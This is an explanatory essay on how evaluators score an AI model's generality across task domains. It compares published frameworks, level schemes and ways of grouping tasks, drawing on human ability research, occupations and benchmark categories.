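# Scoring how general an AI model is across task domains

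## What a generality score measures

A generality score measures how much of a stated range of tasks an artificial intelligence (AI) model can handle, and how well. For most of the field's history, nobody needed one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only played chess, so its designers could judge it by how well it played. The large language models behind today's chatbots translate letters, write software, solve equations and describe photographs, and none of these tasks is their sole purpose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) states that general-purpose systems lack the obvious target for evaluation that a system built for one task has.

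A generality score combines a model's results across different tasks into one number. Evaluators have to choose the tasks themselves and interpret results that are usually uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in subjects from law to graduate-level science, but they do worse in languages that are rare in their training data and struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

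### From tasks to scores

A task is a kind of problem given to a model, such as translating a letter from French. A task instance is one problem of that kind, such as translating a particular letter. Evaluators observe a model's performance only on instances, so they might give it two hundred letters and use the share it translates acceptably as its score on the task.

The division of work into tasks is partly convention. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, point to O*NET, a database of what people do in their jobs. Its most detailed list has 19,500 entries, with separate ones for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them, while a coarser list has 300 activities. A model that can recommend policies can presumably advise on them too, so simply counting tasks would count roughly one skill twice.

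A domain is a group of tasks that evaluators score together as one area of competence, much as a school puts algebra and geometry under mathematics. A partition divides the whole set of tasks into domains so that each task belongs to exactly one. Some tasks are hard to place. A word problem about train times requires both reading and arithmetic, but a partition has to assign it to a single domain. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead allow a single task instance to require several abilities, which is more realistic but takes more work.

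It is also not obvious when two areas should count as separate domains. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains* treats X and Y as separate if someone can learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing the other. This standard is easy to meet, since a child can master arithmetic without algebra, so even school mathematics would split into several domains.

A model's domain profile is the list of its scores, one per domain, before they are combined, much like the grades on a school report card. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile with ten domains, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). For each domain, they would give the system and a large sample of adults the same tasks, then report the percentage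 of adults the system outperforms.

The last term is the competence threshold, the score a model must reach in a domain to count as competent there. Leaving it out produces odd results. One proposal in the forum discussion *Horizontal vs vertical generality* measures breadth by how many listed tasks a thing can "contribute to". The three tasks are inventing a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and forming a cat, which includes catching mice and raising kittens. A cat scores 1, while a pocket calculator scores 2 because engineers and builders both need sums done. Uuk and colleagues raise the same worry about software, noting that a rudimentary autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, but would do so poorly.

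### Generality and capability

A model's capability is the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The chess computer Deep Blue was highly capable but had almost no generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use Susan Schneider's term "savant" for systems that are superhuman in a narrow application and far below people elsewhere. They point out that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. A model can also be general but not very capable. For example, an assistant might set timers, draft short notes, add up a bill and name the animal in a photograph, but fail at anything harder in each of those areas.

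A simple average blurs these two cases together. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model as its expected performance across a range of tasks. For a finite list of tasks this amounts to

G = Σ q(t) · f(t)

where f(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and q(t) is the probability that task t comes up. Take four domains with one task in each, all equally likely. A specialist scores 1, 1, 0 and 0. An assistant scores 0.5 in every domain. Both come out at G = 0.5. Dhar and colleagues recognise the problem, since two systems with the same mean can fail in quite different places, and they add a further measure that takes the difficulty of tasks into account.

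Counting the domains in which each model meets a competence threshold is a cruder way to compare the two. At a threshold of 0.5, the assistant is competent in four domains and the specialist in two, but at 0.6 the assistant is competent in none. A threshold-based score therefore always depends partly on capability, because someone has to choose the level of performance that counts as competent.

### Generality and generalisation

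In machine learning, "generalisation" means a model's performance on data it was not trained on. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier that learns from many labelled pictures of cats and dogs and then sorts new pictures correctly. The classifier generalises well, but it performs only one task, so its generality across any wide range of domains is close to zero.

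A model can also have breadth without generalisation. If a developer trained it on examples of every task in the stated range, it could pass in every domain and still fail on the first task outside those domains.

The word "generality" can mislead here, because Chollet uses it for the highest grade of generalisation: the ability to handle entirely new tasks anywhere within human experience. This usage reflects an objection to breadth scores. Chollet argues that developers with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill at a given task, so if they know a test's contents in advance, adding more tasks only measures more skill gained through such training. Burnell and colleagues partly share this concern and ask for private test tasks that developers have not seen.

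The objection matters a lot when the score is used to predict how a model will behave outside the tested range. It matters much less when the range already covers the work at hand. A firm that needs letters translated and invoices checked has little reason to care how the model learned to do them. Dhar and colleagues take the practical view and say explicitly that by "generality" they mean observed performance across tasks, not generalisation in the sense of learning theory.

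### Generality and the g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, even when the tests are diverse. The g factor, or general factor, is the single statistical factor that summarises these correlations. Researchers have since found a similar factor in AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 language models and ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

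That percentage describes how the 156 models differ from one another, not how broad any one of them is. It depends on which models are in the group, so it can change even if every model's answers stay the same. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran the calculation on four benchmarks for successive generations of models. The leading factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change in the underlying structure, but the percentage depends on the group either way.

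Researchers can also use the factor to score each model, which looks more like a measure of generality. Krakauer scores 19 models on a scale from 0 for the weakest, Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview. The five benchmarks behind this score carry nearly equal weight, so it is close to an average of standardised results. It measures a model's overall level relative to the other 18, so a model with uneven results across the benchmarks could get the same score as one with even results.

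Evidence from people suggests that a strong g factor in a population is a poor guide to how abilities correlate within any one member. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020), 101 young adults performed nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days each. The g factor was much less prominent in the correlations across days within each person than in the correlations between people, and the within-person pattern varied from one individual to the next. Daily variation in performance is different from breadth, so the study does not bear directly on generality scores.

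### Four choices behind every score

Anyone who builds a generality score from domains has to decide which tasks to include, how to group them, what counts as competent, and how to combine the domains. Burden and colleagues organise their framework around four similar questions, including which tests to use.

Published schemes differ on which domains to cover, including whether to count physical skills. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance in cognitive terms, includes a sensory and motor domain. Burden and colleagues list sensorimotor interaction among fourteen abilities but leave it out of the four they test, reasoning that many demanding tasks do not need it. A survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), attributes an intermediate position to Morris and colleagues, in which physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required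 for it. A text-only chatbot would lose marks for lacking physical skills under LAPITHS, but not under Burden and colleagues' scheme.

Dhar and colleagues try to avoid a fixed list of tasks with a thought experiment about robots that play sports. An engineer who assumes that handball and badminton are the only relevant games builds a robot that excels at both but fails at polo, while one who optimises over all three games gets a robot that can play them all. The lesson is sound but limited, because someone still had to choose to include polo. The paper's formula represents that choice in q(t), the probability that each task comes up.

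The grouping of tasks into domains varies at least as much. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten domains, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* uses five, and Burden and colleagues use four, even though all three draw on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy from narrow skills up to general intelligence.

Standards of competence differ too. *A Definition of AGI* compares models with a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, and regard a score below that sample's median in any faculty as a significant weakness. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gives a model 1 if it covers a domain, 0.5 if it covers it partially, and 0 otherwise.

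The remaining choice is the aggregation function, the rule that turns a domain profile into one number. Under an arithmetic mean, a model can make up for a weak domain with a strong one, which it can't do if it has to pass every domain. Burnell and colleagues avoid this choice by stopping at the profile.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think these choices defeat the whole project. If one scoring scheme, Model X, gives a system an intelligence level of 3.56, they write, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They are surely right that no neutral way to sort and weight all possible tasks is available. But "always" seems too strong, at least for comparisons. If one AI model scores higher than another on every task considered, no averaging of their scores can rank it lower, however an evaluator divides the tasks into domains. When each model leads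 on some tasks, the ranking can depend on how the evaluator groups and weights them.

### Two models to compare

The table shows how models score on six tasks, three in mathematics, two in language and one in vision. Each score is the share of task instances that a model gets right. The models and their scores are invented.

| Domain | Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.6 |
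| Mathematics | Algebra | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | Geometry | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Language | Translating a letter | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Language | Summarising a report | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Vision | Naming objects in a photograph | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Model A is ahead on three tasks and Model B on the other three. Which of them is more general?

Evaluators need to know what a generality score measures because they use such scores to compare models. Legal duties also depend on the answer, because since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has imposed obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act defines this category partly by "significant generality", and Burden and colleagues set out to make the category measurable.

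## Choosing between a yes-or-no label, levels and a degree

Asking which of two models is more general assumes that generality comes in degrees. Many people instead use the word as a yes-or-no label, calling a chess program narrow and a chatbot general. The AI Act requires a yes-or-no answer because its duties either apply to a model or don't.

Critics of a yes-or-no label often claim both that generality comes in degrees and that it is relative, meaning that a model is general only with respect to a stated range of tasks and a stated standard of competence. Either claim could be true without the other. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) starts from a set of tasks, the probability that each comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. It uses these to define both an average score, which is a degree, and a yes-or-no property that a system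 has if it meets fixed thresholds, so both are relative. In contrast, Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence" (2007) is a degree meant to be absolute, scoring any system on one scale across every environment a computer could simulate.

### Relative to which tasks?

Counting every possible task doesn't remove the need to name a range. Chollet summarises the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, as showing that any two optimisation algorithms have the same average performance across every possible problem.

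For example, a program might see the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and have to predict the third. Of the eight possible sequences, two start with any given pair of digits, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. A program that always repeats the second digit gets four out of eight right, and so does a program that always predicts the opposite. The two programs get different scores only when some sequences count more than others. If the range contains just 000 and 111, the first program gets both right and the second gets both wrong.

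Dhar and colleagues' formula for generality gives every model the same score if every possible task t has the same probability, q(t).

The theorem has limited force because it gives problems with no pattern at all the same weight as other problems. Chollet notes that the tasks that matter in our universe are not distributed this way. Broad competence is therefore possible, but a score has to weight some tasks more heavily than others. Even Legg and Hutter's scale gives more weight to environments with short descriptions. Majumdar adds that an unrestricted set of tasks would include problems that no program can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. If someone restricts the set to make success possible, the definition of generality depends mostly on that restriction.

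Chollet chooses tasks relevant to humans as the scope. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and results on such tests would probably correlate, but no human body is suited to the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that general intelligence is a spectrum tied to a scope of application, and that human-relevant tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He grants that valuing one scope over another is subjective.

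Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that no system can meet a definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. They also argue that a definition covering only some tasks isn't about generality, and they call Chollet's use of "general" in "a limited sense" a contradiction in terms.

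This dilemma depends on treating "general" as an absolute word, but it can be relative, like "large". The phrase "large mouse" isn't contradictory, even though a large mouse is smaller than any elephant. The energy argument also leaves out that tasks share skills, so learning a second task often takes less energy than learning the first.

Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk give a different reply. The two argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true because they assume different budgets, which is a good reason to follow Majumdar and state the budget along with the tasks.

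The standard of competence matters too. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that the chess player Magnus Carlsen is excellent compared with people and poor compared with the best chess programs. Their claim that competence is relative to a standard seems to me hard to reject, whether or not one treats generality as a matter of degree.

### Two columns and what lies between them

Once an evaluator has fixed the range of domains and the standard for competence, a model can be competent in any number of those domains, from none to all. In that sense, generality comes in degrees by definition. This leaves open whether real systems fall in the middle of the scale, and whether a yes-or-no label loses anything important by ignoring the middle.

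*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known classification, a grid with two columns for generality and six rows for performance. A system is "narrow" if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Level 0 is for systems without AI. The levels above it are Emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (at least the 90th), Virtuoso (at least the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). In this grid, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a Virtuoso Narrow AI, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT is an Emerging AGI.

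Performance thus has six grades and generality has two. This fits poorly with the same paper's definition of generality as the range of tasks for which a system reaches a target performance threshold, since a range can be wider or narrower. Morris and colleagues also hold that physical skills add to generality, which makes sense only if generality comes in degrees. Their grid lists leading language models in both columns, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent Narrow AI for tasks like writing short essays. The two-way split looks more like a simplification for the table than a view about what generality is.

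They acknowledge that they don't specify which tasks make up the general column, whether some tasks are compulsory, or what proportion a system must pass. They mention 90% as an example of a possible rule but don't adopt it. They expect the right figure to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also perform unevenly across tasks.

Other researchers have added categories to the split. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a "Broad" category for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, uses three scopes of generalisation.

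### Five levels of generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to a yes-or-no label because forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how narrow or general it is. They write that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". They propose five levels of generality and place four existing systems on them. An additional null level, G.0, is for a system that can't perform a task in any domain.

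| Level | Name | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Single speciality | Master "one specific task, such as a single game", without transfer even to close neighbours | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Task domain mastery | Show mastery "across a closely related set of tasks" with similar structure and objectives, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Multiple task domain mastery | "operate successfully across different task domains involving different cognitive capabilities", such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
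| G.4 | Majority task domain mastery | "successfully operate across the majority of human cognitive task domains" | None given |
| G.5 | Fully general AI system | "fulfil the entire suite of human cognitive tasks across all domains" | None given |

The Waymo car handles several driving and navigation tasks, so it is broader than AlphaGo and much narrower than a chatbot. A grid with only two columns, narrow and general, would put it in the same column as AlphaGo.

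Five levels still group together systems that differ in generality. On the ten-domain list that Burnell and colleagues use, an agent that operates successfully in two domains and one that does so in five would both be at G.3, while a sixth domain would lift the second agent to G.4. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a level even though Claude could also control a browser and other software. The levels also lack a standard of competence, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no percentile or pass mark for "mastery" or for operating "successfully".

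The larger problem is that "the majority of human cognitive task domains" is undefined without a list of domains. With a competence threshold of 0.7, only the three mathematics scores of Model A in the earlier table are high enough. If the domains are mathematics, language and vision, Model A is competent in one out of three, which fits G.2. If an evaluator counts arithmetic, algebra and geometry as separate domains, it is competent in three out of five, which is a majority. If these five stood for all human cognitive domains, Model A would be at G.4, two levels higher, even though its answers hadn't changed.

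Counting tasks instead of domains doesn't help, because tasks have no natural size either. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) calls a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. Its example is a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. The model's use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (predicting the next piece of text). The model does only one thing if its use is next-token prediction. It looks very general if its use is social media, but so does encryption software, which social media also depends on.

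El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the functions a system offers to other software. An advantage of this count is that it can be made from outside the system. It also ignores internal complexity, just as a company's product can be specialised even if delivering it takes accountants, lawyers and engineers. But a chatbot might offer a single function, "send text and receive a reply", through which users can request thousands of things. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that some functions are more general than others and that their approach is not fully rigorous. Their definition also counts what users can ask for, even if the system does it badly.

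*Defining AI Agents*, the September 2026 survey of criteria for AI agents, already uses these levels. It gives formulas for properties such as tool use and predictability, but for generality it gives only the scales of Morris and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, side by side. It describes both as "five gradations of generality", although it also explains that the levels of Morris and colleagues depend on performance. A reader could easily misinterpret a level number taken from the survey, because the two scales rank AlphaGo and ChatGPT in opposite orders. The scale of Morris and colleagues puts AlphaGo at level 4 and ChatGPT at level 1, while that of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel puts AlphaGo at level 1 and ChatGPT at level 3.

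### A continuous scale

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, reject the yes-or-no view outright and describe general intelligence as a continuous spectrum. Their score, the g-index, rewards a system for solving unfamiliar tasks after little training. The system writes a small program for each test task, and the evaluator compares it with a reference program. Each task contributes

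√( e^(12θ) · Σ Wᵢ · e^(10Ωᵢ) / (ρ + Eᵢ) )

and the g-index is the average contribution. Here θ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the system's program matches the reference. The sum runs over the domains in the training data. Ωᵢ is the distance from the test task to the nearest training task in domain i, with 0 meaning that the solutions are identical. Wᵢ falls as the number of training examples in the domain rises, Eᵢ rises with the computing used, and ρ stands for knowledge built into the system beforehand.

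The g-index measures how efficiently a system learns, not how many domains it can handle, but it is still a good test of what a continuous scale offers. Any improvement in θ raises the score, whereas a scale with levels can miss small improvements. The units, however, are arbitrary. Raising θ from 0.9 to 1 multiplies a task's contribution by e^0.6, or about 1.8, but would multiply it by about 1.35 if the 12 were a 6. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues set the constants by looking at trends in their experiments, so a g-index twice as high doesn't mean a system is twice as general.

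They then divide their spectrum into four levels, which they call approximate demarcations to aid discussion. Level 0 covers systems that follow hard-coded rules and face no uncertainty. Level 1 covers distances up to about 0.15, level 2 distances from 0.4 to 0.7, and level 3 distances above about 0.85. Some distances belong to no level, such as the 0.297 they measured between programs that search Google and programs that search Google and save the results. The experiments also provide little evidence about most of the spectrum, since the average distance between training and test tasks was 0.09.

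A continuous scale may not rank every pair of models. At a threshold of 0.7, Model A is competent only in mathematics and Model B only in language, so ranking them still requires deciding how much each domain counts.

### The case for a yes-or-no label

A yes-or-no label is useful for enforcing a duty, because the enforcer eventually has to decide whether the duty applies, and "somewhat general" doesn't settle that. A label can also be much easier to check. An official can find out in minutes whether a model accepts varied instructions in ordinary language, whereas a domain profile requires test questions for every domain and prior agreement on what the domains are.

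A yes-or-no label may also reflect a real difference between narrow and general systems. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) observes that a narrow system typically needs some human reprogramming or reconfiguration when its context or specification changes even a little. A chatbot user can get a translation by typing a different request, while a chess program would have to be replaced with a different program. If this is a difference in kind, counting domains could make it look like a difference of degree.

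The need for a yes-or-no decision is a weak argument against using degrees, because a cut-off turns a degree into a label. *A Definition of AGI* uses a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system on each family of tests, such as reasoning or memory, by its worst result in that family. It then sets a threshold in every family for each level. Legal cut-offs can also be applied to a degree.

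A yes-or-no label can't be converted back into a score. Suppose a regulator labels models "general" if they score 0.6 or higher. Models scoring 0.61 and 0.95 get the same label. If the regulator later raises the cut-off to 0.7, the old labels don't show which models should lose theirs, so someone has to go back to the scores or run the tests again.

A yes-or-no label is also fragile near its cut-off. Majumdar proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose the label. An average score between 0 and 1 is more stable. If one thousandth of the probability shifts from some tasks to others, the average moves by at most 0.001. With a cut-off of 0.6, a model scoring exactly 0.6 could therefore fall to 0.599 and lose the label, even though its score had barely changed.

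Levels reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, says it is harder to change the standard for AGI after a model meets it with the levels of Morris and colleagues than with a single yes-or-no test. But it finds no established procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. The names of the levels also vary, with the fourth called "Virtuoso" in the 2024 text of Morris and colleagues and "Exceptional" in *Defining AI Agents*.

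The argument that a quick check takes less work than a full set of scores is harder to answer. For an obvious case such as a chess program, the full scores add very little useful information. An agency could reasonably use the quick check for obvious cases and measure the rest, as long as it says what the check stands in for.

### What would show a natural break

The case for a yes-or-no label would be much stronger if there were a clear gap in generality between single-purpose models and models that can follow instructions, because the cut-off would no longer be arbitrary. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel test for such a gap.

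An obvious test is to score many systems on the same range of tasks and look for a gap between those competent in one or two domains and those competent in most, with few systems in between. The gap should survive when evaluators regroup the tasks or change the competence threshold. Otherwise, it might come from how they defined the domains.

Even a robust gap between narrow and general systems could exist only because companies can sell chess programs and chatbots but nothing in between. Researchers could avoid this problem by building the missing systems themselves. They might train similar models on one, two, four, eight and sixteen kinds of task, with and without training to follow instructions, and test them all on domains absent from the training data. If the number of new domains each model handles rose steadily, that would be evidence against a break. A sudden jump would support one,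 especially if it appeared only with instruction training.

Evaluators could also record whether a person has to write a request, supply examples, retrain the model or write new code to get each system to do a new task. The contrast in *Generative AI vs. AGI* suggests that chatbots would need only the request and older systems would need new code. But the same paper allows that real systems may show "varying degrees of limited generality", and the ability to follow instructions may also come in degrees. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition of general intelligence that rejects "a single yes/no proposition" and uses a scorecard instead, with "instructability" as one dimension alongside topics, tasks, modalities and languages.

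A model might also accept any request in English but fail at most of them. If the break lies in instructability, it would separate systems by what users can ask of them, which is close to what El-Mhamdi and colleagues count. Evaluators would still have to measure how many of those requests a model handles competently.

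## Dividing tasks into domains

To count the areas in which a model is competent, an evaluator needs a list of areas. Some evaluators start from psychologists' research on human abilities, some from the jobs people do, and some from the categories of existing tests. Others group tasks based on the models' results.

### Human abilities

Psychologists have been grouping mental tests for more than a century, mainly with factor analysis, the statistical method behind the g factor. A researcher gives many tests to many people and calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates. If people who recall words well also tend to recall faces well, and both skills correlate less with judging shapes, the researcher groups the two memory tests and separates them from the shape test.

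The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory combines the results of many such studies into a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing, and each of these contains narrow abilities such as induction or spatial scanning (searching a complicated picture, like a maze, by eye). *A Definition of AGI* calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and notes that almost all major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards it by the 2000s. It also cites critics of the theory.

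The ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* come from the broad abilities.

| Domain | What it covers | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, correct usage | Find the warranty period in a document; correct typos |
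| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several bags |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, inferring what others believe, planning, adapting to feedback | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order |
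| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing stored knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | List uses for a pencil; avoid describing a Napoleonic campaign that never happened |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images and video | Count the people in a picture; find the way through a maze |
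| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | Transcribe a talk; say whether two rhythms match |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds |

These tests are illustrations, and evaluators can replace them with better ones as they appear. Some are clearly meant for machines, such as generating a short video of somebody typing. The list leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure mental rather than physical abilities. It also leaves out the specialised know-how that people are paid for. Social skills are split among the other domains. For example, reading a face belongs to visual processing, and working out what another person believes belongs to reasoning.

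An advantage of a list like this is that it doesn't depend on which tests are popular. It includes long-term memory storage because people need to remember what happened yesterday, whether or not anyone has built a convenient benchmark for that ability.

### Whether a human map fits machines

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, and machines may differ along other lines. For example, *A Definition of AGI* tests both letter recognition and writing clear paragraphs in its reading and writing domain. An adult who can write clear paragraphs can almost always recognise letters, but GPT-4 got full marks for writing and none for letter recognition because it had trouble with the parts of words.

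*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gives a more general reason for doubt. It examines Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on people's decisions in 160 psychological experiments and that predicts such decisions well. On one classic decision task, models without that training matched people's behaviour about as closely as Centaur did. The paper argues that human-like results are therefore poor evidence of human-like mechanisms. It doesn't discuss CHC theory, but its argument applies here too, because a machine that gets its results through different mechanisms needn't have weaknesses that cluster the way a person's do.

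Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. If every adult can tell that a photograph and a sketch show the same cup, the scores don't vary and no factor appears, even though a machine might fail.

*A Definition of AGI* replies that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". This is a good reason to expect a general system to remember, see and reason, but a weaker reason to divide those abilities the way psychologists divide them in people. The list of human abilities works as a checklist of what to test, but a single score for reading and writing can hide a split like GPT-4's.

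Burnell and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind framework appeared in March 2026, concede more to the objection. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and they note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They also consider only what a system can do, not how it does it, which addresses the worry about mechanisms but not the one about grouping.

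Eight of the ten domains are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and inhibition). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these eight.

Both frameworks have ten domains drawn from research on the human mind, but the lists differ. *A Definition of AGI* gives memory three domains, while Burnell and colleagues give it one and add another for learning. Burnell and colleagues also have a domain for social cognition but none for mathematics, and they include knowledge of science and mathematics in memory. They don't make speed a domain because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it across all the domains.

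Some of these domains are hard to score at present. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They launched a public contest to build the missing evaluations when Google announced the framework.

### Occupations

Another way to divide tasks is by occupation. O*NET, a US government database, lists the tasks involved in each occupation. OpenAI used it to build GDPval, a test of professional work that it released in September 2025.

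*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. GPT-4o classified each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, after weighting each task by relevance, importance and frequency. In each sector, the team kept the five qualifying occupations with the highest total pay. The final list has 44 occupations rather than 45 because it includes only four from retail trade.

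Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

Occupations suit questions about employment, because an evaluator can score a lawyer's brief as a whole without separating the reading from the reasoning. They also make it fairly easy to avoid overlap between domains. Many occupations exist in several sectors, so Patwardhan and colleagues assigned each one to the sector that employs the most people in it. This rule is clear, but it puts private detectives under retail trade and supervisors of office staff under health care, so a "retail" score would be a poor guide to how well a model could help run a shop.

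GDPval's list of occupations, published in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), has no schoolteachers, cooks or builders. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude physical work and tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, private data, proprietary software or communication between people. Each task comes with full instructions, but OpenAI acknowledges that in practice a lawyer might have to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right approach.

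Better task descriptions may not close this gap. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that social scientists who study work have repeatedly found that people do more than their prescribed tasks, and that people often can't state the rules they follow. Any division that starts from written task lists will miss some of what people do.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, which brings the combined total to 80 occupations. The new tasks are longer, taking experts a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval's published tasks.

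### Benchmark categories

Many evaluators use the categories that come with existing tests, such as the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. These categories are easy to use, and scores are already available for many models, but nobody designed them to divide up the whole range of tasks.

Benchmarks divide some fields more finely than others. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) sorts 67 test sets, including MMLU's 57 subjects, into 15 subject areas. Its clinical medicine area includes eight of the MMLU subjects, among them anatomy, nutrition, college medicine and professional medicine, so an average over the original subjects would count medicine eight times. A subject's name can also be a poor guide to its content. The paper puts business ethics under law because most questions in that subject are about corporate governance and directors' duties.

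The same paper also groups the 67 test sets by the kind of reasoning they require. MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, is grouped with anatomy when the sets are divided by subject, but with two sets of mathematics problems when they are divided by reasoning, because all three require several dependent steps. Both divisions are sensible, and each puts every test set in one group.

Benchmark categories also reflect what is easy to test. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software such as a web browser. They used a language model to match the benchmarks' examples to O*NET's occupations and work activities. Most examples were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and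 legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders favour work with clear written instructions and answers that are easy to check.

It is harder to say how much these benchmarks leave out. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that public benchmarks test only 24 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, with nothing for physical and managerial activities such as operating vehicles or resolving conflicts. Wang and colleagues report that their collection, which includes simulations of physical and social tasks, covers 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%) on their own list. However, they count an activity as covered if a single example matches it, so most activities could still receive very little testing.

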